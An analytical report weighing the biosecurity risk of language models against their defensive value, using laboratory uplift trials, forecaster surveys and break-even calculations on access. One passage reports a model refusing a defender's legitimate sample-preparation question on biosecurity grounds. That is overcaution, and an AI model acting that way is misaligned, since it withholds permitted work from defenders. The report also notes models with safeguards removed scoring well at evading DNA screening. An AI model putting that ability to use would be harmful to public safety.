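| Skill | Time to acquire |
|---|---|
| Basic manual techniques | Days with supervision, weeks without |
| Running a written procedure in order and on time | Weeks to months |
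| Recognising common failures | Weeks to months |
| Adapting a procedure to local conditions | Months to years |
| Diagnosing failures that nobody has documented | Years |

Jia and colleagues accept that the skills at the bottom of the table are real barriers, but argue that the simplest routes to misuse need only the skills at the top, which huge numbers of people already have. American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biology and biomedical science in 2022, and some 7,500 students a year take part in iGEM, a genetic engineering competition. Training material is easy to find, and many procedures still work despite a fair number of mistakes.

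Those students mostly learned from teachers, in working laboratories, with classmates who could show them their mistakes, while an isolated attacker has none of that help. The figures are better evidence that many people could become capable than that someone with only a laptop could. They also point to people the Active Site trial excluded, who already have the basic skills and would need a model only for the rest.

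In the trial, more than half of the internet group learned to grow cells without a teacher or a model, although Hong and colleagues had expected the need for tacit knowledge to make this difficult. This result supports SecureBio's position. But 17 of the 29 people who had a workable plan for the DNA task still failed at it, which supports the other side.

Several moderate obstacles can also combine into a large one. Suppose a beginner has a 69 per cent chance of growing the cells, which was the success rate for people with models, a 41 per cent chance of assembling the DNA with a correct plan, and a 50 per cent chance of producing the virus, which is a made-up figure. If the three are independent, the beginner has about a 14 per cent chance of succeeding at all of them. That is nearly three times the rate in the trial, but most beginners would still fail, even in a laboratory that someone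 else had equipped.

An attacker could also practise for longer than the trial's participants did, so the trial was a short test for estimating danger. Its 39 half-day sessions over eight weeks came to 156 hours, or about four weeks of full-time work. By SecureBio's own estimates, that is roughly when people start to become competent at following a procedure. More time would also raise the success rate of people without models, so it's unclear whether the gap between the groups would grow or shrink.

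Models may have more trouble with the skills at the bottom of the table. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) took 20 real decisions from the records of drug discovery and genomics laboratories, gave AI agents the evidence available at the time and asked them to choose the next experiment. It graded each answer on 20 to 22 yes-or-no points taken from the laboratory's decision. GPT-6 Astra met 40.8 per cent of the points and Claude Opus 5.5 met 40.5 per cent. The agents interpreted past experiments well but rarely picked the right next one. A one-sentence hint often showed that they had the relevant knowledge but hadn't seen that it mattered.

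Anthropic's testers had similarly complained that the models' answers showed knowledge of the literature but poor judgment about how to use it. The scores may be slightly too low, because a good scientist could sometimes disagree with the laboratory's choice. A user with some experience could supply the missing hint, which is another reason to think trained people would gain more than beginners.

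Developers are now working on routine laboratory skills as well. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, from November 2026, introduces a test of 100 routine tasks built on raw experimental data, including failed experiments and unclear images. OpenAI wants agents to assist researchers reliably. An agent that could tell from a photograph why an experiment had failed would supply some of the knowledge that participants in 2025 got from videos.

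Jia and colleagues have the better argument about basic skills, since beginners learned one of them faster than expected. The argument that tacit knowledge is a barrier is stronger for whole projects, where an attacker has to notice and fix a mistake that no guide mentions. Neither side has good evidence about how basic skills and tacit knowledge combine in someone who has a current model and a year to practise. SecureBio's scientists wrote the critique of the tacit knowledge barrier and much of the reanalysis that supports the critique, so a check by a separate team would be useful.

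### What forecasters expected, and what nobody has tested

Before the results of the Active Site trial were known, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people to predict them. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues report the median predictions for the three core tasks. Superforecasters are people with a record of accurate predictions.

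| Forecasters | Predicted success with internet only | Predicted success with models |
|---|---|---|
| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| 17 virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77, including 30 biosecurity experts | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists' forecasts of how many people would succeed were the least accurate, perhaps because they had forgotten how hard the work is for a beginner. But they expected a smaller relative gain from models than the superforecasters did, and their two medians imply that models would raise success by about a third. In their combined analysis, Hong and colleagues estimated almost the same gain on the core tasks, 1.32 times. With only 17 virologists and such an uncertain estimate, the match may be luck, but it is a reason not to dismiss the virologists' judgement of what models add.

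After the forecasters learned the results, their median estimate of the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, whether deliberate or accidental, fell only slightly, from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent. Of the 65 who answered a second survey, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. A small change seems about right, because the trial couldn't rule out a doubling.

The forecasters' median prediction for a repeat of the trial was that 7 per cent of people with models would succeed in 2026 and 11 per cent in 2030. Those figures look low if the SecureBio and RAND reanalysis is right, because correcting the advice on the DNA task alone could let many more people complete it. But the forecasters had overestimated the first result by a factor of five, so their caution is understandable.

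Nobody appears to have published such a repeat. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, written in September 2026, still relies for its laboratory evidence on the Active Site trial, whose models are more than a year old. A repeat would also need a better design. By the standard formula, researchers would need about 320 people in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a doubling in the success rate from 6.6 to 13.2 per cent. If they chose tasks that 30 per cent of people could complete unaided, they would need only about 40 in each group to detect a doubling.

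A search of the literature in May 2026 found no public laboratory trial of experts either, and none seems to have appeared since. This gap is the more serious one, because trained biologists already have the basic skills, can tell when an answer is wrong and have much less left to learn than students do. If models ever make a dangerous difference, it may therefore show up first among trained biologists. A trial of experts could be smaller, because more participants would succeed without help. But it would be harder to run safely, because tasks difficult enough to challenge experts are closer to those that researchers have good reason not to set.

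## How much defensive gain would offset a higher risk of attack

Who should have access to a model depends on how much it helps defenders as well as how much it helps attackers. Beginners who get better at laboratory work cause harm only if some of them want to start an epidemic and succeed, and releasing the model might also help other people stop one. Comparing the two effects requires a common unit, such as deaths per year. The available numbers are poor because nobody has carried out the kind of attack that worries people most, but they are enough to estimate roughly how large the defensive gain would have to be and to identify the assumptions behind that estimate.

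### From uplift to expected deaths

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025), a report for the non-profit research organisation GovAI, gives one of the few public estimates of the risk of attack. It covers only attacks in which one to five people, acting without orders from a state or a terrorist organisation, make a virus that starts an epidemic, defined as an outbreak that kills more than 10,000 people within three years. Aum Shinrikyo falls outside the report's scope because more than five people worked on its weapons.

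Righetti asks what would change if language models crossed two thresholds and nobody added safeguards. The first is crossed if a laboratory trial finds that the share of science and engineering graduates who can make a virus as complex as influenza within three months is ten percentage points higher with models than without. No published trial has found a gain that large. The second threshold is crossed if, in a planning exercise, graduates with models write attack plans that a national security panel scores at 7 out of 9 on average. Teams with only the internet scored 3.5 in an earlier RAND exercise.

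The calculation multiplies six numbers, four of which differ between groups of people. The arrows show what Righetti changes once models cross both thresholds.

| | Laboratory biologists with PhDs | Science and engineering graduates | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with the training and money | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Share who could make the virus in a laboratory | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% |
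| Share of those who would also overcome obstacles such as DNA screening and the police | 67% | 26% | 26% |
| Attempts per year for every million capable people | 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |

Righetti's summary tables label the third row as the share who would be caught, but the calculation uses it as the share who succeed. The other two numbers, which are the same for everyone, are a one-in-five chance that a release grows into an epidemic and 2.5 million deaths if it does.

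On these assumptions, the yearly chance that a lone attacker causes an epidemic rises from 0.15 per cent to about 1.0 per cent. Expected deaths rise from 2,000 a year to 14,000, with a 90 per cent interval of 1,200 to 305,000. Righetti values the extra 12,000 deaths at about $100 billion a year, which meets OpenAI's definition of severe harm, and recommends targeted safeguards.

Multiplying out the table gives each group's share of the risk. Before the change, biologists with PhDs account for about three-quarters of the risk, although they are fewer than one in a thousand of the people counted. After the change, the graduates account for about 60 per cent.

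The result of the hand calculation also depends heavily on intent. Righetti doubles the rate at which graduates and others make attempts, assuming that people are more willing to try something they expect to work. Without the doubling, the yearly chance would reach about 0.7 per cent instead of 1.1. So nearly half of the increase comes from a guess about motivation, which a laboratory trial can't test. One reviewer considered raising the rate but found it "too speculative", and two others made similar comments.

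The starting rate is uncertain too. Past cases suggest that about two people in 30 years might have chosen an epidemic weapon if they could have made one, or 0.01 attempts per million graduates a year. Plots to kill American presidents suggest a rate closer to 0.1. Righetti's figure of 0.03 is between the two. Public records probably miss plots that the police stopped or the plotters abandoned.

### Medians and means

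Righetti's printed results are lower than the printed inputs imply. A 0.15 per cent chance of 2.5 million deaths gives 3,750 expected deaths a year, but Righetti gives 2,000. With language models, the product is about 26,000, but Righetti gives 14,000.

This is probably because the figures are different kinds of average. The 2.5 million is the mean of a range from 100,000 to 10 million, and the worst epidemics raise it. If the values are lognormally distributed, meaning that their logarithms follow a bell curve, the median is one million. The 2,000 and 14,000 are medians from 100,000 simulations with varied inputs. Multiplying a median probability by a mean death toll therefore overestimates the median result.

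This matters for policy because anyone trying to minimise deaths over the long run should use means. Fitting lognormal curves to Righetti's intervals gives means of roughly 8,000 deaths a year before and 58,000 after, about four times the medians. Righetti's abstract calls the difference between the medians 12,000 "additional expected deaths per year", but on Righetti's own assumptions the expected increase is probably several times that.

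### What reviewers and forecasters thought

Six subject-matter experts and five superforecasters read a draft of Righetti's report and gave their own estimates. The group's medians were somewhat lower than the report's. They put the yearly chance at 0.1 per cent before and 0.6 per cent after, and expected deaths to rise from 2,000 to 8,000, with an interval of 550 to 250,000 around the 8,000. The experts alone expected deaths to rise only from 5,000 to 7,000.

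This agreement is weaker support than it looks, because the reviewers had seen Righetti's figures and might have stayed close to them. Even so, some reviewers' ranges for the same number didn't overlap. One reviewer didn't believe AI would solve a lone attacker's technical problems, while another expected AI to have a stronger effect than most people did.

A larger group made forecasts without seeing Righetti's. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, published in July 2025, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading general forecasters estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 killing more than 100,000 people. Their estimates include laboratory accidents, which Righetti leaves out.

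The median expert put the chance at 0.3 per cent, or 1.5 per cent if a model could match the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. Several other hypothetical abilities raised the estimate by about as much. The institute polled the experts between December and February, according to TIME, and most expected models to gain these abilities between 2030 and 2040. OpenAI's o3 matched the virologists in April 2025.

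That doesn't mean the risk is now 1.5 per cent. Parry and colleagues ran their first survey after o3 had passed the test, and the median forecast for 2028 was still 0.3 per cent, even though they also counted outbreaks that did $1 trillion of damage. The earlier experts may have assumed that a model so good at answering questions would be just as good at helping people in a laboratory.

Parry and colleagues also asked how the forecasts would change if a repeat of the Active Site trial found much higher success rates. If 25 per cent of people with models completed the core tasks and only 5 per cent of people without them did, the median forecast would be 0.7 per cent. If half of participants succeeded, it would be 1.3 per cent. A fivefold uplift only about doubled the forecast risk, so forecasters expect the risk to grow more slowly than laboratory success, which is reasonable given the obstacles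 that the trial left out.

The experts and general forecasters in the July survey had similar medians, but people within each group disagreed widely. Their estimates of how many people could make a virus spanned several orders of magnitude. Righetti found that answers about whether a known design could cause an epidemic clustered at two extremes. In the later survey by Parry and colleagues, the middle half of forecasts ran from 0.005 to 1 per cent, a 200-fold range. This range narrowed after people saw the trial results and one another's forecasts. People probably learned something from the evidence, but they may also have moved towards the group.

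Nobody can check these forecasts against a record of attacks. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) contrasts biology with computer security, where experts can consult decades of incident data, and recommends panels that include both biological weapons experts and people who work in biodefence. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) adds that even the baseline is uncertain because groups of experts disagree. The two main sources also aren't independent, because Righetti used the institute's survey to inform several inputs and recruited the five superforecasters from its participants.

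### What safeguards might do

When the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts about safeguards, the median expert put the yearly risk at 1.25 per cent if models enabled half of non-experts to make influenza. The estimate fell to 0.4 per cent if governments also required the most capable models to stay closed, with protections against people tricking them into dangerous answers, and required DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders. Together, the two measures removed about nine-tenths of the increase in risk.

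This is encouraging for people who want a capable model on the market with limits on its use. But the 0.4 per cent is the estimate for both measures together, so the reduction can't all be attributed to restrictions on models. It's also a forecast of how well safeguards would work, made by people who had underestimated how quickly models would improve.

### The break-even point

Righetti estimates the harm from wide access but doesn't set it against a defensive benefit. The following break-even calculation does, using Righetti's results but going beyond anything in that report. It needs four quantities:

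- *A₀* is expected deaths per year from attacks before wide access.
- *A₁* is expected deaths per year from attacks after wide access, if defences stay the same.
- *N* is expected deaths per year from natural epidemics.
- *d* is the share of all these deaths that better defence prevents.

Without wide access, the yearly total is *A₀ + N*. With it, the total is *(1 − d)(A₁ + N)*. The two are equal when

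*d = (A₁ − A₀) / (A₁ + N)*

With Righetti's medians of 2,000 and 14,000, the defensive gain needed depends heavily on *N*, the number of deaths from natural epidemics. To break even, defenders have to prevent 86 per cent of deaths if *N* is zero, but only 1.2 per cent if *N* is one million.

Published estimates of *N* lie between those extremes. Righetti's guidance to reviewers puts the chance of a pandemic that kills 30 million people at 1 per cent a year, or 300,000 expected deaths a year. Fortune's *Disease forecasters are convinced there’s a 27% chance of another COVID-like pandemic* (2023) reports a higher estimate by Airfinity, a disease forecasting company, of 27.5 per cent over ten years, or about 3.2 per cent a year. If such a pandemic killed 20 million people, Righetti's figure for COVID-19, the expected toll would be about 630,000 deaths a year.

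| Attack deaths per year, before and after | *N* = 0 | *N* = 300,000 | *N* = 630,000 | *N* = 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers' medians: 2,000 and 8,000 | 75% | 1.9% | 0.9% | 0.6% |
| Righetti's medians: 2,000 and 14,000 | 86% | 3.8% | 1.9% | 1.2% |
| Approximate means: 8,000 and 58,000 | 86% | 14% | 7.3% | 4.7% |
| Upper ends of Righetti's intervals: 35,000 and 305,000 | 89% | 45% | 29% | 21% |

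The last row is crude because it pairs the 95th percentiles of two sets of simulations, and the gap between those two values isn't the 95th percentile of the gap. The pairing has some justification, though, because some uncertainties, such as how many people want to start an epidemic, would raise both figures together.

The first column shows that wide access is very hard to justify if attacks are the only concern, because defenders would have to prevent at least three-quarters of attack deaths just to cancel out the added risk. The case for wide access therefore depends on the protection that vaccines, surveillance and clean air also give against natural disease.

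With Righetti's medians, defenders have to save an average of 12,000 lives a year whatever *N* is. A larger *N* only makes this a smaller share of the total. If a pandemic that kills 30 million people comes once a century, defenders would have to save 3.8 per cent of those lives, or over a million, when it arrives. If its deaths were spread evenly over three years, that would be like ending it about six weeks early. There is little evidence on whether language models can give defenders a gain of that size.

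The break-even share of 3.8 per cent is probably too low. It is 14 per cent when calculated from the approximate means, which are the better measure of expected deaths. If the epidemics in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey killed 2.5 million people on average, its estimated rise in risk from 0.3 to 1.5 per cent would increase expected deaths from 7,500 to 37,500, and the break-even share would be about 9 per cent.

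The formula also assumes that better defences prevent the same share of deaths from attacks as from natural epidemics, but an attacker could choose a pathogen that the new defences handle badly. If those defences prevented no deaths from attacks, the share of natural deaths they would have to prevent to offset the added risk, with *N* at 300,000, would rise only from 3.8 to 4 per cent using Righetti's medians, but from 45 to 90 per cent using the upper ends of the intervals.

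Defenders would also have to prevent a larger share of deaths each year if their defences were delayed. Suppose the risk of attack increases at once but the defences take five years to build. Using the medians, defenders would have to prevent 5.1 per cent of deaths in each of the remaining 15 years to break even over 20 years.

### Wide access compared with vetted access

The comparison so far has been between wide access and no access, but access could also be limited to vetted defenders. This can provide some of the defensive benefit, so only the additional defensive gain from wide access counts in its favour.

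Suppose, with made-up numbers, that vetted access prevents 3 per cent of deaths. Suppose also that stolen accounts and dishonest insiders raise expected attack deaths from 2,000 to 3,000. With *N* at 300,000, the yearly totals are:

| Access | Share of deaths prevented | Expected deaths per year |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0% | 302,000 |
| Vetted defenders | 3% | about 293,900 |
| Everyone | 5% | 298,300 |

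Wide access passes the break-even test here because it leads to fewer deaths than giving nobody the model, but it leads to about 4,400 more deaths a year than vetted access. To do better than vetted access, it would have to prevent more than 6.4 per cent of deaths, which means the people excluded by vetting would have to contribute over half of the defensive gain.

In general, if vetted access prevents a share *v* of deaths and leaves attack deaths at *Aᵥ*, wide access has to prevent an additional share of at least

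*(1 − v)(A₁ − Aᵥ) / (A₁ + N)*

The extra defensive gain needed to favour wide access shrinks as *Aᵥ* approaches *A₁*. If attackers can easily get a comparable model elsewhere, vetting barely reduces the number of attacks, so a small contribution from the defenders it excludes is enough. If attackers can't, those defenders have to contribute a lot.

Righetti's figure of 14,000 attack deaths assumes no mitigation, so it does not apply to a public hosted model with safeguards. If safeguards and DNA screening removed nine-tenths of the increase, as the Forecasting Research Institute's median expert expected, attack deaths would rise only to about 3,300, and the break-even share would be about 0.4 per cent. The safeguards could also reduce the defensive gain.

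### State attacks and extreme outcomes

Righetti chose lone attackers partly because they are among the least able to succeed today, so a model has the most room to improve their chances. The estimate leaves out attacks by states and larger terrorist groups, and attacks with weapons that don't spread from person to person, such as anthrax released from an aircraft. Righetti suggests treating the result as a lower bound on the total biological risk from models that cross the thresholds. Including these attacks would raise the break-even share, though nobody has published an equally detailed estimate of how much.

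Economic damage affects the comparison less. Righetti estimates that a pandemic costs about $0.6 million in lost output for each death, on top of the deaths themselves. Natural epidemics also cause such losses, so including the losses raises the estimated harm on both sides and changes the break-even share very little.

Extreme outcomes matter far more. Righetti's main estimate uses a death toll with a 95th percentile of 10 million. In a second scenario, AI or other tools also help attackers find more dangerous viruses, and the 95th percentile rises to 100 million. Median expected deaths then reach 52,000 a year, and with *N* at 300,000 the break-even share rises from 3.8 to about 14 per cent.

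Even that may leave out the worst possibilities. Suppose wide access also added a one-in-10,000 chance each year of an attack that killed a billion people. That would add 100,000 expected deaths a year, more than eight times Righetti's median increase, and raise the break-even share to 27 per cent. The defensive gain needed therefore depends on whether the chance is one in 10,000 or one in 100,000, which no survey or trial could reliably determine.

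Other researchers have tried to include such outcomes. *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* describes a 2022 forecasting tournament with 169 participants, whose forecasts covered the use of biological weapons by states and other groups. A separate survey asked about human extinction from engineered pathogens. Superforecasters and experts both thought biology was less likely than AI or nuclear weapons to cause a catastrophe or extinction.

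*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) uses forecasts from the same tournament to weigh the benefits of science as a whole against its dangers. It tries to infer how deadly a period of advanced biotechnology would be from estimates of the chance that a biological catastrophe kills 1, 10 or 100 per cent of humanity. A similar calculation for language models would require an estimate of how much of that danger they add.

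Comparing yearly deaths also leaves out that extinction would prevent all future generations from existing. Someone who counts this as an additional loss would want a much larger defensive gain before accepting even a tiny increase in the chance of extinction.

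## What defenders gain from language models and what holds them back

Wide access to a capable model is worth its risks only if defenders gain enough from it to reach the break-even share. So far, language models seem to have saved defenders some time on reading and writing. There is much less evidence that they speed up the slow steps, such as clinical trials, that largely determine how soon protection reaches people.

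### Reading reports and writing assessments

Much biosecurity work is office work. In early 2024, Chen, Holub and Tice interviewed nine biosecurity experts about their daily tasks and judged that language models had high potential to automate about half of those tasks, such as gathering information from papers, reviewing safety forms and writing memos. Seven of the nine already used language models, three of them often. They complained of shallow answers, mistakes and poor references.

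The 50 per cent figure is the interviewers' own estimate. It is a share of tasks, not hours, so a form that takes ten minutes a week counts as much as a report that takes two days.

Nine interviews are enough to reveal common problems. If a third of all biosecurity experts had a certain complaint, a random sample of nine would include at least one of them 97 per cent of the time. But nine people are too few to reliably estimate what share of experts use language models. Even in a random sample, seven users out of nine would be consistent with anything from 40 to 97 per cent of the field. This sample also included five people from non-profits and only one from government, so it's a poor guide to public health agencies.

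*Efficacy of a Large Language Model Data Extraction System in Evidence Reviews* reports a trial in Japan that measured how much time a language model saves in extracting facts from research articles. Five experienced reviewers at a national infectious disease centre worked on articles about mpox, either with summaries written by OpenAI's o3 or from the articles alone. They took an average of 27.5 minutes per article with the model and 34.5 without it. After adjusting for differences between reviewers and papers, the researchers estimated a saving of 7.9 minutes, but the 95 per cent interval ran from 1.5 minutes slower to 17.3 minutes faster. If the estimate is right, a team reading 200 papers in the first week of an outbreak would save about 26 hours.

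Defenders may not need the most capable models to extract data from outbreak reports. *An Epidemiological Knowledge Graph* (2025) compared how well models extracted disease names, countries, dates and case numbers from World Health Organization (WHO) outbreak reports. The best open-weight models rivalled OpenAI's commercial models and occasionally beat them. Two of the best open-weight models had only seven billion parameters, which is small enough to run on a good laptop.

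European researchers want people to check AI's results. The Joint Research Centre's *AI can improve disease surveillance in Europe, but human oversight remains essential* (2026) describes exploratory research in which AI helped combine scattered outbreak information faster than manual review. Consoli, Bertolini and colleagues (2026), in *The Digital Health Perspectives*, also expect generative AI to speed up public health work, but warn about privacy, unequal benefits and medical misinformation.

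### Early warning

The best result from a system in daily use comes from WHO's African region, where 44 of 47 countries use Epidemic Intelligence from Open Sources. The system scans news, social media and, in some countries, local radio for signs of unusual illness. In ICT&health's *How data and AI help detect and fight Ebola outbreaks* (2026), Etien Luc Koua of WHO Africa says epidemic intelligence has cut the time to detect an outbreak from seven days to two. If cases double every week, an outbreak is about 40 per cent smaller when it's found five days sooner.

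That is a large gain, but Koua doesn't credit it to language models, and software was scanning the news for outbreaks long before ChatGPT. *From fragmented to integrated surveillance in LMICs*, an article about low- and middle-income countries, reports that the company BlueDot used more than 100 sources in 65 languages to warn of COVID-19's spread nine days before WHO's official alerts. WHO (2026) wants every country to be able to detect new threats within 24 hours by 2030.

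Language models could improve these systems by interpreting untidy text, such as a doctor's notes. *The Performance of Large Language Models in Extracting Intestinal Symptoms* explains that older programs, which search for set keywords, handle everyday expressions and negation poorly, so they might count "no diarrhoea" as a case of diarrhoea. Programs that learn from labelled examples do better, but experts must first label many notes, which is slow when the disease is new.

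Researchers have also built agents for early warning of outbreaks. *EpiGuard* (2026) describes one that gathers evidence, chooses forecasting methods and writes reports. Its developers tested it on a past outbreak of cyclosporiasis, an intestinal illness caused by a parasite. Using 12 weeks of case counts, EpiGuard forecast the next four weeks and detected the rise in cases before the official notice, while the comparison methods mostly missed the rise. *ARIES* (2026) describes a set of agents that answer questions using up-to-date outbreak data.

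A test on one past outbreak can't show how often EpiGuard would raise an alarm when nothing was wrong. Suppose a system watches 1,000 districts in a week when one has a real outbreak, and it raises a false alarm in 2 per cent of the others. Health workers would then get about 20 false alarms along with the real one. Someone has to investigate each signal, as *Requirements and Implementation Challenges of Automated Outbreak Detection Systems* points out. An agency with too few investigators would gain little from a more sensitive system.

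Poorer countries have further problems. Internet connections fail, old data systems don't work with new ones, and developers often train forecasting models on epidemics in rich countries. Language can be an obstacle too. *Early Detection and Surveillance of Infectious Disease Outbreaks in Nigeria* evaluated Nigerian Pidgin search terms for four weeks on EPIWATCH, an outbreak-monitoring platform.

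Sequencing all the genetic material in a patient's sample or in wastewater can also give early warning. Specialised software sorts the millions of fragments by comparing them with known genomes. Language models are more useful for related tasks, such as writing analysis code or explaining an unexpected match.

There is little evidence on how well language models do this. In *Asking open models about molecular biology*, Constantinides and Quick asked several models a research question about preparing patient samples for this kind of sequencing. Quick, an expert on the subject, scored the best answers from two Chinese open-weight models, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, at 85 per cent, and Claude Opus 5's at 75 per cent. The newer Opus 5.5 refused to answer on biosecurity grounds. DeepSeek's answer cost five cents. One question scored by one judge isn't enough to rank the models, but in this case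 a safeguard withheld help that a defender could easily get elsewhere.

### Planning a response

During an outbreak, health agencies need to estimate how the disease will spread and which measures would slow it. *EpidemIQs* (2025) describes a system of AI agents that takes a question about an epidemic, searches the literature, writes code, simulates the spread through a network of contacts and drafts a paper. The system finished every run, at an average cost of $1.57. Human raters gave its work an average score of 7.98, compared with 5.06 for a single agent based on GPT-4.1 and 5.68 for one based on o3.

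The raters compared one AI system with another, so the scores don't show whether an epidemiologist plans better with EpidemIQs than without it. Its developers describe it as a proof of concept and have not yet evaluated it on a current outbreak.

### Screening DNA orders

DNA suppliers' screening programs check ordered sequences for similarities to known dangerous ones. Design tools can produce proteins that do the same job as dangerous ones but have unfamiliar sequences, which screening can miss. Microsoft's researchers found this gap and helped suppliers patch it. *CRC-Screen* (2026) addresses the related problem of screening reliably when a sequence comes from a group of organisms unlike those the program was trained on.

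The evidence that language models can evade screening is stronger than the evidence that they can improve it. GPT-6.2 Astra, with all its biological safeguards removed, scored 69.8 per cent on SecureBio's test of evading commercial screening programs. Suppliers could use the same ability to have a model attack their own programs, then fix the gaps it found.

A model could also help suppliers check customers, for example by comparing an order with the buyer's published research. Nobody seems to have published a measurement of how much time this would save or how many suspicious orders it would catch.

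### Laboratory evidence and decisions

A model that helps design diagnostics and countermeasures has to interpret experiments and choose which to run next. BioBasicsBench, the test of routine laboratory work that OpenAI released in November, covers interpretation. OpenAI and Ligo, a company that designs enzymes, built its 100 tasks from real experiments, using material such as microscope images, instrument readings and photographs of bacterial colonies.

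GPT-6 Astra earned 66.7 per cent of the available points, up from 43.8 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to DeepTech's *AI科学家的最后一关* (2026), an article in the Chinese technology press. In one task, Astra told two patterns of results apart but matched them to the wrong samples, so it picked the wrong colony. In another, it missed some colonies and counted blank spots as colonies, so its count was about 12 per cent too high. OpenAI cautions that a higher score doesn't mean a model can make reliable judgments in a laboratory. A scientist can catch a miscount by looking at the plate, so a model could be useful as a second reader well before anyone should rely on it alone.

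Models are worse at choosing the next experiment than at identifying what something is. The best agents met about 41 per cent of the criteria in LabBench, a test by the company Gamow Labs. Reilly and colleagues found that agents met 47 per cent of the criteria about identification but only 21 per cent of those about choosing, committing or ranking. No agent met any of the 13 criteria about which experiment should come first.

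GPT-6 Astra's average score on five tasks rose from 33 to 64 per cent when Reilly and colleagues added a one-sentence hint to each. They ran each hinted task only once, and Gamow Labs is looking for partners who want data like this, so it benefits from showing that models have room to improve. Still, the result favours a public health laboratory, where experienced scientists can supply the hint, over an isolated attacker.

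Models have also struggled to run experiments. For the test AI Scientists' Last Exam, researchers connected seven models to two automated laboratories and carried out 4,079 real chemistry experiments. DeepTech reports that GPT-5.5 scored 90.74 at finding the right mixtures in simulation but 16.46 on real equipment. When the equipment began dispensing the wrong amounts without warning, the models got back on target in 12 of 20 runs. In one run, Claude detected a change but kept using the old measurements in its calculations until the last round.

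Language models have done better on narrow problems where a laboratory can test many ideas quickly. OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks connected GPT-5 to an automated laboratory, which tested more than 36,000 recipes for making proteins without living cells. The cost of production fell by about 40 per cent. OpenAI's *Measuring AI's capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025) reports that GPT-5 made a routine DNA-copying procedure 79 times as efficient. Unlike benchmark scores, these are gains in real laboratory work, but each improves only a single step in a long process. OpenAI also measured them on its own product, and attackers could use some of the same techniques.

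### From a genome to a vaccine

Moderna's COVID-19 vaccine shows how much of that process a model could shorten. The dates below come from the milestones the company published in 2020.

| Step | Dates in 2020 | Days | What a model could help with | What mostly sets the pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the design | 11–13 January | 2 | Comparing designs and earlier research | Knowledge of related viruses |
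| Making the first batch for people | 13 January – 7 February | 25 | Planning and troubleshooting production | Equipment and materials |
| Preparing for the first injection | 7 February – 16 March | 38 | Drafting trial plans and applications | Safety tests and regulators |
| Early trials | 16 March – 27 July | 133 | Analysing data and finding trial sites | How volunteers' bodies respond |
| Large trial | 27 July – 30 November | 126 | Recruiting people and checking records | How soon enough people fall ill |
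| Final review | 30 November – 18 December | 18 | Answering regulators' questions | Regulators' judgement |

The whole process took 342 days, from the publication of the virus's genome to emergency authorisation in the United States. The 326 days often quoted for a COVID-19 vaccine refers to the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine, which Britain authorised on 2 December.

A model that produced the design instantly would have saved two days. Human trials took 259 days, about three-quarters of the total. The large trial had to recruit 30,000 people and wait for some of them to catch COVID-19. Its final analysis used 196 cases. A model could help find places where infections are rising, but it can't make immunity develop faster. Asimov Press' *Levers for Biological Progress* quotes Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who names "data, the speed of the physical world, and intrinsic complexity" as the main obstacles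 to applying intelligence to biology.

The design took two days only because scientists had spent years studying related coronaviruses. For a less familiar family of viruses, such research might be the slowest part, and a model could shorten it considerably. The gain would be largest if scientists did this research before an outbreak.

Small time savings elsewhere could also add up. If a model shortened every step except the large trial by a quarter, which is an optimistic guess, the vaccine would arrive 54 days sooner. Companies would still have to produce it in bulk. In 2020 governments paid manufacturers to start production before the trials had finished, so that doses were ready when regulators approved the vaccines. People also have to be willing to take the vaccine. A chatbot could answer their questions in their own language, but it could spread false claims just as easily.

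### Do attackers face the same limits?

Attackers and defenders face much the same limits in the laboratory. Cells grow at the same rate for both, and both need equipment, materials and repeated attempts. This may partly explain why novices with models did so much better on Zhang and colleagues' computer tasks, while Hong and colleagues found no significant gain in the laboratory.

Attackers face far fewer delays than vaccine developers after the laboratory work, because they skip trials, approval and mass production. Only the first two steps in the vaccine table have a close equivalent for an attacker, and those took Moderna 27 of its 342 days. A model that became very good at laboratory work could therefore remove most of an attacker's difficulties but only a small part of a vaccine developer's. Tests of laboratory skill are more useful for estimating danger than another rise in scores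 on written questions.

Attackers, though, have to work in secret, and they can't run a clinical trial, so they may not know whether a pathogen would spread as they hope.

Some defences avoid most of the delays that vaccines face. Health agencies can start using a better early-warning program as soon as it works, and DNA suppliers can install a patch in an afternoon. In these areas, defenders have the best chance of using a new model before attackers do.

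### Which tasks need wide access?

Defenders don't all need the same model, and some of the most common tasks require no detailed knowledge of dangerous pathogens.

| Task | Best evidence of a gain from language models | Who needs a model | Does it need dual-use biology? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading reports | About eight minutes saved per article, possibly by chance | Anyone who tracks disease | Rarely |
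| Early warning | An accurate forecast of one past outbreak | Clinics and health agencies everywhere | Rarely, except in some sequencing work |
| Planning a response | Good ratings for simulated epidemics | Agencies, plus outsiders with useful skills | Rarely |
| Screening DNA orders | None measured; models can find gaps | DNA suppliers and their software developers | Often |
| Designing countermeasures | Gains in single laboratory steps | Laboratories that can test the designs | Often |

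The defensive tasks that need the most users mostly require little dangerous knowledge. A nurse reporting an unusual cluster of fevers needs a model that understands the local language, not one that can troubleshoot a virology experiment. A small open-weight model or a hosted one with narrow filters would be enough.

Suppliers and vaccine laboratories are more likely to need the blocked answers, but there are fewer of them and most are known institutions. Vetted access can serve them if it comes in time. OpenAI ended the research preview of GPT-Rosalind on 11 September and now offers the model to eligible organisations worldwide, according to an update to its *Introducing GPT-Rosalind-5.5* (2026).

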